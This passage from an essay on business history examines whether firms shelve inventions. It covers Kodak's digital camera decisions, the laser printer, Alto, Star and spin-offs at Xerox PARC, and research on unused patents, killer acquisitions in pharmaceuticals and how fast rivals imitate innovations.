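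If that account is right, Kodak shelved a working invention for fear of losing sales of its existing products. The evidence is thinner than in AT&T's case, where a historian found the managers' own memoranda. The evidence for Kodak's motive is what Sasson, one of the inventors, remembered a quarter of a century later. Still, he had little reason to make it up, and his account fits how managers had reacted to the CBS story.

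The decision probably mattered less than it sounds. In 1991 Kodak began selling a similar camera, the Professional Digital Camera System (DCS), which put a 1.3-megapixel Kodak sensor in the body of a Nikon film camera. That was enough for sharp five-by-seven-inch prints, according to IEEE Spectrum. Cameras in the first series cost $20,000 to $25,000, and Kodak sold 974 of them from 1991 to 1994, or roughly 240 a year. A camera launched in 1989 would presumably have found even fewer buyers, and such small sales could hardly have hurt Kodak's film business. Managers may have worried more that the camera would make photographers doubt film's future.

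Kodak's decision did not keep digital cameras from the public. Fujifilm, its main Japanese rival, unveiled one in 1989, and a company called Dycam followed in 1990. Kodak had shelved its own design for about two years, while other companies were already working on theirs.

### Kodak's years as a digital camera maker

Kodak went on to sell dozens of digital cameras. The most important early one was the QuickTake 100, which Kodak designed and manufactured for Apple to sell under Apple's name. It came out in 1994 and sold 80,000 units in its first year. Vinokurova and Kapoor describe this as an eightfold increase in the number of digital cameras sold up to that point. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Bankrupt Kodak loses a key Apple patent ruling*, writes that Apple had approached Kodak, though Kodak had already set up a group to make cameras for other companies to sell.

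Worldwide sales of digital cameras passed one million a year in 1999. Digital cameras were outselling film cameras by 2002, although Sasson dates this to 2003. Kodak led the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, with a share of more than 20% in 2004, and probably ranked third worldwide, behind Canon and Sony.

But the market lead brought in little profit. In 1992, a stock analyst estimated Kodak's operating losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year. The digital business did not break even until 2003. Meanwhile, film sales were shrinking, and Kodak's fell by 20% globally in the third quarter of 2005 alone. Kodak turned to inkjet printers in 2007, hoping that ink would bring in steady profits as film once had. Apple launched the iPhone that year. Smartphones soon made a separate camera unnecessary for most people, and people printed fewer pictures because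 they could share them on a screen. Kodak ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

Patents were one part of Kodak's digital business that did make money. Kodak required other camera makers to license them, and Vinokurova and Kapoor say the fees became an important source of revenue as film declined. Snopes credits Sasson's 1978 patent with earning substantial sums, but under American law it would have expired by 1997, before digital cameras sold in large numbers. Much of the money must therefore have come from later patents, which Kodak would not have had if it had abandoned the technology.

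Just before the bankruptcy, Kodak planned to auction more than 1,000 patents, estimated to be worth several billion dollars. That estimate came during what an expert quoted by IEEE Spectrum called a "gold rush" in patents, driven partly by firms that bought them to collect licence fees or sue. In July 2012 Kodak lost an important ruling in a patent dispute with Apple, its old customer.

### Willy Shih's defence of the managers

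Willy Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003 and later became a professor at Harvard Business School. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, Shih (2016) argues that Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming and tracked how fast it was replacing film. He says they avoided discussing the problem in public because they thought that would speed up the decline, and critics mistook their silence for ignorance.

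He thinks the deeper problem was that digital cameras were too easy to make. Colour film was hard to manufacture. A factory had to coat a 60-inch-wide roll of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals as it moved at 300 feet per minute, and then cut and package it, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. A good engineer could build a digital camera by buying all the main components and putting them together. More than 70 firms had entered the market by the end of 1998, with over 250 models between them.

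Kodak also could not shrink its film business cheaply. It had to spread its factories' high fixed costs over fewer and fewer rolls. Film expires, so Kodak could not make a large batch and store it for years. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single production roll. Smaller batches would have raised the cost of each roll, but dropping a product pushed its users, especially professionals, towards digital cameras. Film for cinemas kept the factories busy until cinemas went digital too.

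Another difficulty was that many shops earned large profits from developing and printing film, which also brought customers in several times for each roll. As film declined, the shops had no particular reason to stay loyal to Kodak and could buy paper and chemicals from Fujifilm instead. Shih admits that managers did not fully recognise how badly digital photography would damage the printing business.

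Shih rejects the charge that Kodak held back its digital cameras to protect film. From the mid-1990s until 2003, Kodak put them in a separate division, which built a leading market share before phones with cameras took the market away. Shih ran that division, so he has an interest in defending its record, but other evidence supports much of what he says. Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak was forecasting as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, which is close to what happened. The ease of making digital cameras, rather than competition from phones, can explain why Kodak earned so little from them before 2007.

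### Were the decisive years earlier?

Shih joined Kodak 22 years after Sasson built his prototype and eight years after the 1989 camera, so critics can accept his whole account of the late 1990s and still argue that Kodak had already missed its chance. IPWatchdog does so, blaming a lack of investment in the 1970s and suggesting that Kodak should have partnered with young electronics companies such as Fairchild, which made the CCD in Sasson's prototype.

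The argument that Kodak buried the digital camera is stronger for the late 1980s, when Kodak led the world in high-resolution sensors, than for the 1970s, when the technology still had far to go and Kodak was already doing a lot of research. Shih says Kodak had little hope of becoming a competitive volume supplier of sensors because its skills were in chemistry, whereas Sony was an electronics company that needed sensors for its video cameras. But he also says Sony "jumped in early", which gives the critics some support. Sasson told MegaPixel that Kodak often "lost its resolve" on projects it had started, including sensor production and professional digital cameras.

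Kodak also worked hard on products that kept film in use. With the Photo CD, launched in 1992, customers still shot film but received their pictures on a disc as well. Each image had about 18 megapixels, and Kodak hoped the quality would make early digital cameras look unacceptable. Vinokurova and Kapoor write in a working paper that managers were trying to postpone the change in their most profitable markets. Shih's separate division was therefore only part of Kodak's response to digital photography, though postponing the change is different from burying the technology.

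### Would an earlier launch have saved Kodak?

An earlier launch could have won Kodak more of the digital market, but that market was worth much less to it than film. Suppose a customer used Eastman's twenty rolls of film, at $5 each. At a 70% gross margin, Kodak would make $70 on them, before any paper or chemicals. If it made 10% on a $300 digital camera, it would earn $30 and sell no film afterwards. These prices are illustrative, but managers across the industry saw the same difficulty. Polaroid's chief executive said of digital photography in 1997, "I think there's revenue there, but I am not sure about profit".

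Kodak could not have ended the use of film much sooner on its own, either. Consumer digital photography also depended on cheap memory, home computers and better screens, and Kodak controlled none of them. If it had launched the 1989 camera at once, some newspapers might have switched sooner, but most families would still have been using film ten years later. Kodak also could not have preserved the film market by refusing to sell digital cameras, because its competitors were already selling them.

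A bigger and earlier commitment might still have helped. Kodak could have built a stronger position in sensors, or used its film profits to buy a company in a better business. In the mid-1990s it briefly considered buying Apple, which was then struggling, but its managers expected a clash of cultures. They also held talks about selling Kodak itself with companies including Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, but found no buyer.

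Fujifilm made the same product as Kodak and faced the same decline. Both companies sold digital cameras, but Shih attributes Fujifilm's success to using its skills in chemistry and high-speed coating to make other complex materials. Fujifilm also expanded into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Shih points out that Kodak would have had to give up a great consumer business to do the same, which few managers would have found easy.

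Kodak had tried something similar. In 1988 it bought a drug company, Sterling Drug, for $5.1 billion, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 chemical compounds it had accumulated through its film research. It borrowed heavily for the purchase, and several drugs disappointed in trials. By 1993 Kodak had $9.5 billion of debt, and film was the only one of its main businesses generating significant cash. In 1994 it sold Sterling's businesses for about $6.2 billion, and around the same time it spun off its chemical company to concentrate on photography.

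Kodak therefore narrowed its business to photography shortly before film sales collapsed, while Fujifilm found other uses for its expertise. One comparison cannot separate good judgement from luck, and Fujifilm was a smaller company with less to replace. Its survival does little to show that Kodak should have launched a digital camera sooner, because Fujifilm did not replace its film profits with digital cameras.

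## Why did others profit most from Xerox PARC's computer inventions?

Xerox had a more promising opportunity than Kodak, whose digital cameras were never likely to earn what film had. In the 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed much of the technology behind the modern personal computer, which led to an industry far larger than copying. Xerox made a great deal of money from one of PARC's inventions, the laser printer, but other companies built large businesses on most of the others.

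Xerox could afford the research because it had a near-monopoly on copiers, with at least 90% of a $1.7 billion American market in 1972, according to IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World*. Patents protected this market, but Xerox had first won it with an unusual way of charging, described in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002). The 914 copier cost about $2,000 to make, when a typical office copier sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM declined to help market it. In 1959 Xerox, then a small company called Haloid, decided to lease the machine for $95 a month. The lease included 2,000 copies a month, and each further copy cost four cents.

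Offices ended up making about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days, that came to 40,000 copies and a bill of about $1,600, so a 914 could earn back most of its manufacturing cost in a month. But by the end of the 1960s, copier revenue was growing more slowly, and Xerox's managers looked to computers for a second business. In 1969 Xerox bought the computer maker Scientific Data Systems for about $900 million, and in 1970 it opened PARC.

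### What PARC had working in the 1970s

PARC's Alto was a computer for one person that fitted under a desk, at a time when most computers filled a room and served many people at once. The first was running by April 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), which draws on interviews with PARC's staff. The Alto stored every point on its 600-by-800 screen separately, so a single black-and-white picture needed 480,000 bits of memory. This was expensive, but it let the Alto draw any typeface or image, while an ordinary terminal showed only text in a single typeface. PARC's researchers were betting that memory would become much cheaper within a decade.

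The Alto also had an early graphical user interface, which let people point at things on the screen with a mouse instead of typing commands. Doug Engelbart had invented the mouse at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, and Xerox had licensed it. A text editor called Bravo showed a page much as it would look in print. Smalltalk, a programming system from Alan Kay's group at PARC, had windows that overlapped like sheets of paper.

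Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs developed Ethernet, a network that connected the Altos through a shared cable. A computer waited until the cable was clear, then sent its data in a packet labelled with the recipient's address. If two packets collided, each sender waited a random interval and tried again, which made a second collision unlikely.

Gary Starkweather, an engineer who had moved to PARC from another Xerox laboratory, invented the laser printer. He used a laser to draw a page from a computer's data onto a copier's drum, and the copier then printed the page on ordinary paper. By 1973, one of these printers was printing documents that Altos sent over the Ethernet.

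Xerox's own staff used this technology heavily. About 200 Altos were in daily use by the end of 1976. *The Xerox Star* (1989), written by several designers of that later Xerox computer, says the company eventually built more than a thousand Altos and that its internal network grew to thousands of machines, including the Alto's successors. Employees wrote reports, sent email and joined hobby clubs on the network. Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology used Altos and laser printers to produce a textbook on a simpler way to design computer chips. By 1985, more than 100 universities were teaching the method.

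Xerox donated 50 Altos to Stanford, Carnegie-Mellon and MIT in 1978, according to an article from the period reprinted as Mac History's *Computer History*. Researchers at these universities soon judged other personal computers against the Alto. But Xerox never put it on general sale.

### Why Xerox sold the printer but not the Alto

Even the laser printer had trouble reaching customers. In 1972, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory invited bids to supply five laser printers. A Xerox executive refused to let the company bid because it might lose $150,000 if the printers needed repair as often as copiers did.

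In 1974, a committee at Xerox headquarters was leaning towards a different kind of printer over PARC's laser printer. Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, flew two vice presidents to California overnight to see the laser printer working, and the committee changed its mind. PARC's researchers were already fitting lasers to used copiers, but Xerox insisted on waiting for a new copier model, so the laser printer did not go on sale until 1977.

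IEEE Spectrum reports that profits from the laser printer repaid, with interest, everything Xerox had invested in PARC during the laboratory's first decade. A laser printer was largely a copier with a new source of images. Xerox could sell it to the same large organisations through the same sales force, and send the same technicians to repair it. Xerox also earned more when customers printed more pages, as it had with the 914 copier.

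The Alto did not fit Xerox's business nearly as well. Xerox had closed Scientific Data Systems in 1975, and until 1976 it had no department for turning PARC's prototypes into products. That year PARC proposed a mass-production version, the Alto III, and Xerox rejected it on August 18. Xerox shelved the Alto, but a new department went on to develop the ideas behind it.

Price was an obstacle. The first Alto cost Xerox $12,000, and a commercial version might have sold for $40,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto*. Xerox was also bad at making decisions about computers. In 1978 PARC built a portable computer, the Notetaker, and researcher Larry Tesler spent a year flying around the country to show it to executives. Tesler recalled that executives would promise to buy 20,000 if he talked to another executive in another state, but the executives never managed to meet.

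Cannibalisation does not seem to explain much in Xerox's case. The Alto and the laser printer led offices to use more paper, although some people had expected the office of the future to do without it, which would have been alarming for a copier company. Douglas Fairbairn, a former PARC technician, thought the laboratory had produced more paper than any other office. Xerox's managers had less reason to fear the Alto than Kodak's had to fear the digital camera, but they had no obvious way to make money from the Alto.

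### What went wrong with the Star

Xerox did try to sell a computer based on the Alto. The Star, released in April 1981, was a networked computer for office professionals. Its screen looked like a desktop, with icons for documents and folders. Xerox launched it as part of a new line of office equipment and had a sales force second in size only to IBM's, according to *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future*, a Fortune article reprinted by GUIdebook. The trade press praised the Star, but few customers bought it.

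A single machine cost between $16,500 and $17,000, depending on the source, but customers also needed a network and a shared printer. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom put the price of a system for three people at more than $100,000. The journalist Michael Hiltzik, in *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo that made Apple what it is*, puts a full installation with multiple terminals at $250,000.

Danish (1984), in *Xerox Star and Macintosh*, wrote that he would be surprised if Xerox had sold more than 10,000 Stars. The Westport Tech Museum gives a total of about 25,000, which may include later sales. Either way, the Star was doing badly by February 1984, when Xerox cut the price of one model from $15,055 to $9,995 (The Wall Street Journal, *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another*, 1984).

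The Star was also a closed system. Customers could use only the programs Xerox supplied, which at first did not include a spreadsheet. The designers later wrote that spreadsheets may have done more than word processing to bring personal computers into business. They also thought people liked the Alto partly because they could write their own programs for it. If Xerox had sold even a few hundred Altos to outside customers in the late 1970s, it might have learned this before designing the Star.

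The designers also admitted that they had paid too little attention to cheap, stand-alone personal computers. IBM released one in August 1981, four months after the Star. Xerox did not launch a much cheaper successor to the Star until 1985. It cost $6,340 and could run IBM PC software with an optional processor.

Apple made some of the same mistakes. Its Lisa had a similar interface and was aimed at the same customers, but it failed because of its high price and poor performance, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. In 1984, Apple replaced it with the Macintosh, a cheaper, more open computer. The Macintosh came eleven years after the first Alto and three years after the Star, which gave Xerox plenty of time to use its lead.

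### What Xerox agreed to share with Apple and 3Com

Xerox invited Apple into PARC, contrary to the popular story that Apple stole the graphical interface from there. Xerox wanted to buy shares in Apple before the company went public, and in 1979 Apple's Steve Jobs offered it 100,000 of them at $10.50 each, or $1.05 million in total, in return for a look at PARC's technology.

Xerox may have invested in Apple partly to lower its manufacturing costs. A speaker in a talk transcribed by Mac History recalled that Xerox was worried about those costs and hoped Apple might make its machines cheaply.

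PARC gave Apple two demonstrations. The first covered mostly technology that was already public. Jef Raskin, an Apple employee with friends at PARC, told Jobs that the researchers had held back their best work. Jobs complained to Xerox headquarters, which ordered PARC to show more. Adele Goldberg, one of Smalltalk's developers, objected because she saw Apple as a competitor and still hoped Xerox would sell Smalltalk. Tesler had almost given up on Xerox and was happy to show Apple everything.

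At the second demonstration, in December 1979, Jobs said it would be nice if text scrolled smoothly instead of jumping a line at a time. Dan Ingalls, another of Smalltalk's developers, made it do so by changing a few words of code while the system was running. On most systems, a programmer would have had to rebuild a large part of the program, which could take hours.

Apple's engineers were already working on a graphical display for the Lisa when they visited PARC, and one of its main programmers, Bill Atkinson, had read about Smalltalk as an undergraduate, according to Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit*. Atkinson told Hiltzik that the demonstration mainly gave him confidence that he could solve the problems he was having. The Computer History Museum accepts that PARC greatly influenced the Lisa, but says Apple's engineers built its interface from scratch.

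It is less clear whether the deal allowed Apple to use what it had seen. Danish wrote in 1984 that Apple had licensed Star technology for the Lisa, but in 1989 Xerox sued Apple for $150 million over the Macintosh display. A judge dismissed the suit after Xerox gave up its last remaining claim to appeal sooner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Dismisses Xerox’s Suit Against Apple* (1990).

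Xerox also let a new company use Ethernet. Metcalfe left PARC in January 1979, frustrated by Xerox's slowness, and founded 3Com to sell networking equipment. Xerox gave him a non-exclusive licence to its four Ethernet patents for $1,000. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox set this low price deliberately. It wanted to connect its printers and workstations to computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and needed Digital's help. The two companies worked with Intel to make Ethernet an open standard that any manufacturer could adopt. The licence served Xerox's existing business well, but Xerox's managers gave little or no weight to what else Ethernet might be worth.

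Sometimes Xerox gave up an invention it did not want. David Thornburg, a PARC researcher, built a touch-sensitive tablet that could replace the mouse for drawing. Xerox did not apply for a patent and eventually let him have the design. He started a company that sold the tablet for home computers, as the Koalapad, for less than $100.

### What left with PARC's researchers

PARC's researchers also took what they knew to other companies, without any such agreement. Tesler joined Apple in 1980 and recalled that it "understood what we had a lot better than Xerox did" (Hiltzik 2011, *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC*). Tom Malloy, who had worked on a later version of Bravo, also went to Apple, where he wrote the Lisa's word processor. Charles Simonyi, one of Bravo's main authors, went to Microsoft and led the development of Word, which descended directly from Bravo.

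Many of these researchers left because they had spent their whole careers at PARC and wanted a change, and by the early 1980s other companies were investing in similar work. Many were also tired of waiting for Xerox. James Mitchell, who left in 1984, said it was frustrating to see computers like the Lisa come out when PARC had better prototypes.

Tesler had also stopped believing that PARC's lead was safe. When Robert Taylor, who ran PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, insisted that PARC had all the smart people, Tesler replied that there were hundreds of others, including some at Apple. Taylor told him to hire them. Tesler thought this was impossible and said he decided at that moment to leave.

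John Warnock and Charles Geschke helped develop Interpress, a language that tells a printer how to draw a page, at Xerox. They wanted to make it an open standard, as Ethernet was becoming, but Robert Adams, who ran Xerox's printing division, could not see how the company would make money by giving the technology away. Warnock and Geschke argued for more than a year. After Xerox rejected their plan, they left to found Adobe and develop a similar language, PostScript.

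Xerox opened Ethernet to other manufacturers, and it became the dominant standard for local networks. But Xerox kept Interpress to itself, and Adobe's PostScript became the standard for desktop publishing instead. The Star's designers later wrote that Xerox had kept its technologies proprietary for fear of losing its competitive advantage, and that it might have done better to release them or sell them early. Holding back did not stop the industry from adopting a standard, and it left Xerox with little influence over the choice.

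### How 35 spin-offs fared

3Com and Adobe were spin-offs, new companies formed to exploit technology developed inside an older one. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough studied 35 Xerox spin-offs formed over about twenty years, starting in 1979. He included a company only if it was legally separate from Xerox, it used technology that a Xerox research centre had worked on for at least a year, and at least one Xerox researcher had left with that technology. The company did not need Xerox's approval.

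*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) found that spin-offs did worse financially when Xerox had a larger initial shareholding or when a Xerox insider was chief executive, and better when venture capitalists held more of the board seats. Chesbrough attributes the worse results to the way Xerox managed the spin-offs rather than the shareholding itself. His interviews suggested that Xerox steered them towards opportunities close to its own business, while outside investors encouraged them to search more widely.

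These are correlations among only 35 companies. Venture capitalists try to choose companies that will succeed, so having many of them on a board may partly reflect that the company already looked promising. Xerox may also have kept closer control of the spin-offs that resembled its own business, whatever their prospects.

By June 2000, two of the most successful spin-offs, 3Com and Adobe, were together worth about two and a half times as much as Xerox. The stock market valued 3Com at $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at roughly $13 billion. Technology shares were still very expensive after the dot-com boom, which raised the spin-offs' valuations. Much of their value also came from work they had done since leaving PARC, so Xerox gave up far less than $32 billion.

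Many spin-offs did much worse. Metaphor, which helped office workers search company databases, sold itself to IBM in 1991 for less than its investors had put in. LiveWorks, which made electronic whiteboards, closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

### How Adobe found a different way to make money

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom studied six of the spin-offs to understand why some succeeded. They focused on each company's business model, including what the company offered, who paid for it and how much of the work it did itself. Xerox developed complete systems, sold them to large organisations through its own sales force, and made most of its profit from supplies and service. The successful spin-offs ended up with very different models, though several had started with plans similar to Xerox's.

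Adobe is one example. Its founders, Warnock and Geschke, first meant to sell a complete publishing system, including computers and printers. They would have needed a sales force and service network much like Xerox's and faced several competitors with the same idea. Gordon Bell, who had taught Geschke, advised them not to build the whole system. Jobs told them that Apple did not want their hardware and offered to buy just the software. They refused, so he asked for a licence instead.

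That became Adobe's business. PostScript was expensive to develop but cost very little to supply to each additional customer, so Adobe could profit by licensing it to as many manufacturers as possible. Apple, Hewlett-Packard and others built and sold the printers. As more printers and programs used PostScript, it became more useful to its users and harder for them to give up.

Metaphor kept Xerox's approach and sold its software together with its own hardware, through its own sales force. Its co-founder David Liddle said there had been no alternative, because the industry had no common standards in 1982 and the product needed knowledgeable salespeople. But Adobe started at about the same time and also had no standard to build on, which makes his defence less convincing.

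Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose these six cases to illustrate their idea, not to represent all 35. They also warn against the circular reasoning that a company must have had a good business model because it succeeded. Some of the spin-offs that tried new models failed. One of the successes, the document-management software company Documentum, relied on Xerox's sales force at first, and its founders made sure that its software worked with the equipment customers already had.

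### Did Xerox fumble the future?

The title of Smith and Alexander's 1988 book, *Fumbling the Future: How Xerox Invented, Then Ignored, the First Personal Computer*, gives the usual verdict on Xerox, but "ignored" is too strong. Xerox did turn down the Alto III, never made the Notetaker into a product and was slow to respond to cheap personal computers. But it also used Altos throughout its offices and then launched the Star with a large sales campaign. The Star failed partly because Xerox misjudged what customers wanted and what they would pay.

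Chesbrough is more sympathetic to the managers. He argues that they judged each invention by whether it could make money the way copiers did, which worked well for the laser printer and badly for almost everything else. On this view, Xerox would not have earned what 3Com and Adobe later did just by keeping Ethernet and PostScript. The evidence supports him best on PostScript, which became valuable only when its owners stopped trying to sell whole systems. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that Adams may have been right to doubt that Xerox could profit from an open standard.

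But this does not excuse all of Xerox's decisions. Warnock and Geschke spent over a year explaining the alternative to their managers, and Xerox had already seen the case for an open standard with Ethernet. Xerox could also have kept a share in companies it was not suited to run. It asked Metcalfe for $1,000 for the Ethernet licence, but it later kept a stake in Documentum, which it helped set up in 1990. When Documentum went public in 1996, Xerox owned more than 30% of it, worth about $100 million at the end of the first day's trading.

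## How common are unused inventions, and how fast do rivals catch up?

AT&T, Kodak and Xerox are a poor guide to how often shelving an invention is a mistake, because people mainly remember the inventions that later made somebody else rich. They rarely hear about a firm that held back a good product for some years and made more money by doing so.

Well-known cases of shelved inventions can make firms' decisions look worse than they were. As a hypothetical example, suppose that firms shelve 1,000 working inventions, of which 950 would never have made money, and rivals get rich by reviving 40 of the other 50. A historian who collects the well-known cases will find 40 blunders, even though the firms were right 95% of the time. The returns on real patents are also very uneven. According to IESE Business School's account of research by Giacomo Marchesini and Giovanni Valentini, the top 10% of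 patents generate between 48% and 93% of the economic gains, depending on the industry. Only 9% of technological breakthroughs are also economic breakthroughs, so a firm that shelves one has usually not given up a fortune.

### The search for a pattern

Saunders and Levine tried to predict suppression but abandoned the attempt. They drew on forty documented cases from court records, histories and articles, and studied twenty of them closely. They found dozens of relevant factors, including shortage of money, incompetent patent owners and the cost of replacing equipment.

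They sorted the inventions by how much each disrupted existing production methods and whether it opened new markets. They had expected firms to suppress radical inventions more often than routine ones, but they found suppressed inventions of every type. They had also expected more suppression in markets that a few firms dominate. Their cases seemed to fit this, but they lacked the industry data to be sure.

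Even a much larger collection of this kind could not show what makes suppression likely, because it would contain no inventions that similar firms chose to sell. If dominant firms appear in it often, the reason may be that they suppress more inventions, or only that they own more patents and get into more lawsuits. Saunders and Levine also note that people mostly recognise suppression in hindsight, so recent cases are probably missing.

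### How many patents go unused

A survey of ordinary patents avoids much of this problem. For *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (2016), Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues contacted inventors in Europe, Israel, the United States and Japan about applications to the European Patent Office dated 2003 to 2005. They chose one inventor for each of 124,134 applications and received 23,044 answers between 2009 and 2011. Their main analysis covers a little over 8,000 patents and pending applications from private companies.

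Torrisi and colleagues counted a patent as used if its owner had put it into a product or manufacturing process, licensed it, sold it or started a company with it. Firms had used 60.6% of the patents. Another 26.3% were cases of "strategic non-use", meaning that the patents were unused and their inventors said blocking competitors had been an important reason for filing. The remaining 13.1% were "sleeping" patents, which firms had also left unused but had filed for other reasons.

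In the survey sample as a whole, wanting to block competitors made almost no difference to whether a firm used its patent. Blocking was an important reason for filing 67% of all the patents, including most of those that firms went on to use. Together, these figures imply that firms left about 39% of the blocking patents unused, compared with about 40% of the others. The survey therefore does not show that firms bury about a quarter of their inventions to hurt competitors.

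Many of the unused patents may also have covered inventions that were not ready to sell. Torrisi and colleagues note that a firm may struggle to turn an invention into a product, fail to find a buyer for the patent, or wait until the market looks more promising. Some inventors may not have known what their employer was doing with the patent, and those at larger firms were more likely to answer "don't know".

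Large firms left about 44% of their patents unused, nearly twice the share at small and medium-sized firms. Even so, the large firms used a larger share than the Bell companies had in 1934. Large firms can afford to patent ideas that may come to nothing, so fear of cannibalisation need not explain the difference. The unused share also varied by technology, with nearly half of patents unused in chemicals and pharmaceuticals and about a quarter in consumer goods and construction.

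Competition had a mixed effect. When an inventor knew of one competitor seeking the same patent, the firm was more likely to use the invention. With several competitors, the firm was less likely to have a sleeping patent but more likely to hold an unused one to block rivals. Having many competitors may therefore push firms to use their inventions while also giving them more reason to keep rivals from using the ones they leave idle.

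### Do large firms turn fewer patents into products?

In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023) tracked product launches with barcode-scanner data instead of asking inventors. The data covered American consumer goods, from batteries to yogurt, sold between 2006 and 2015. Software matched each patent to the product category whose description was closest to the patent's text. The researchers could then see whether a firm that filed patents on detergent, for example, went on to launch new detergents.

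Firms that filed more patents launched only slightly more products. A 10% increase in patent filings was followed by a 0.4% increase in new products the next year, and the link was weaker for larger firms. Each year, firms in the bottom fifth by sales launched about one new product for every five they already sold. Firms in the top fifth launched about one for every seven, even though they filed more patents. When market leaders filed more patents, their competitors introduced fewer products.

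In Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026), Sara Moreira, one of the researchers, says she thinks cannibalisation is the likely reason. A market leader has more existing sales to lose to a new product, and an extra patent costs it very little because it already employs the lawyers.

Argente and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the data to estimate the share of patents that were "strategic", meaning that they deterred competitors without leading to a new product. The estimates were 61.6% for an average firm and 83.5% for the largest firms. These figures are not counts of shelved inventions. In the model, patents mainly protect new or existing products, so an idea that failed in testing may be classed as strategic.

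Even if the estimates are right, the effect on competition is fairly small. In the model, new products displace old ones 2.5% more slowly because of strategic patents. More than half of the new products in the data came from firms that had never filed a patent. A later version of the study (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) also reports a weaker link between patents and products at larger firms.

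Harford, He and Qiu (2025), in *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization*, found instead that larger companies tended to use more of their recent patents. They compared product announcements from 3,102 listed American companies with the patents each company had applied for in the previous five years. If the wording was similar enough, they counted the patent as used. In an average year, a company used 31.3% of its recent patents in new products.

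The two results may not conflict. Harford and colleagues followed the same listed companies in many industries over time, whereas Argente and colleagues compared market leaders with much smaller firms in consumer goods. The 31.3% figure also depends on how similar two texts must be to count as a match. It covers only one year's products, so a company could use many of the remaining patents later.

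Harford and colleagues introduce their study with the popular story that Kodak buried its digital camera. A computer comparison of patents with products would have marked the camera's patent as unused in the late 1970s, but it could not have shown whether Kodak feared the camera or was still waiting for better sensors.

Large firms may also attempt fewer new products, so a missing product is not necessarily one they shelved. Edwin Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) used data from 108 firms that accounted for about half of American industrial research spending. It found that in most industries, the largest firms did more than their share of basic research but generally less than their share of work aimed at entirely new products and processes.

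### When a firm buys an invention to stop it

A dominant firm can also keep a product off the market by buying the right to develop it. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug through its product Acthar, which treats rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American development rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, one of America's two main competition authorities, accused Questcor of blocking a threat to its monopoly.

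Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tested how common this was by tracking the progress of more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, even after projects changed owners. They compared projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs with projects that did not. A project overlapped if the buyer had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same type of condition in the same way.

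After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than the others. The two groups had progressed similarly before the purchases, so buyers do not seem to have chosen projects that were already failing. They also do not seem to have wanted the companies mainly for their staff, since only 22% of the inventors eventually worked for the buyer. The drop was concentrated in markets with little competition and where the patent on the buyer's existing drug was far from expiring, as one would expect if buyers were protecting sales of their own drugs.

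Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a project and prevent future competition. Purchases of companies whose work overlapped with the buyer's were also unusually common just below the price at which firms had to notify the competition authorities. They infer the buyers' motives from these patterns, so they cannot show that any particular purchase was a killer acquisition. The effect on the public is also uncertain, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new drug companies.

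This is the best statistical evidence that firms deliberately stop promising inventions to protect their sales. But the strategy suits the drug industry unusually well, because drug patents are hard to get around and trials take years, which gives a dominant firm time to see a competitor coming. A firm with many potential competitors would have to keep buying them, and each purchase would protect less of its profit.

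### How soon rivals learn about a new technology

A firm that cannot buy its rivals may hope to keep its inventions secret from them. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They learned from engineers who changed jobs or talked to friends at other firms, from suppliers and customers, from patents, and by taking products apart.

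Production methods can be easier to hide than products, because a firm can use them without letting outsiders see them. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield cites earlier economists who argued that firms can often keep new processes secret. He also stresses that the difficulty of copying varies widely, from DuPont's nylon, which would have been extremely hard to imitate legally, to products that competitors could copy at relatively little cost.

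A rival that knows about an invention still has to build its own version. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost and time of imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The costs included research, development and preparing for production.

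Individual cases varied widely around these averages. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, usually because the innovator had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked, not because the imitation was better. Patents raised the cost of imitation by about 11% in the median case, with a larger effect on drugs than on electronics. Competitors still imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents tended to make imitation slower and more expensive.

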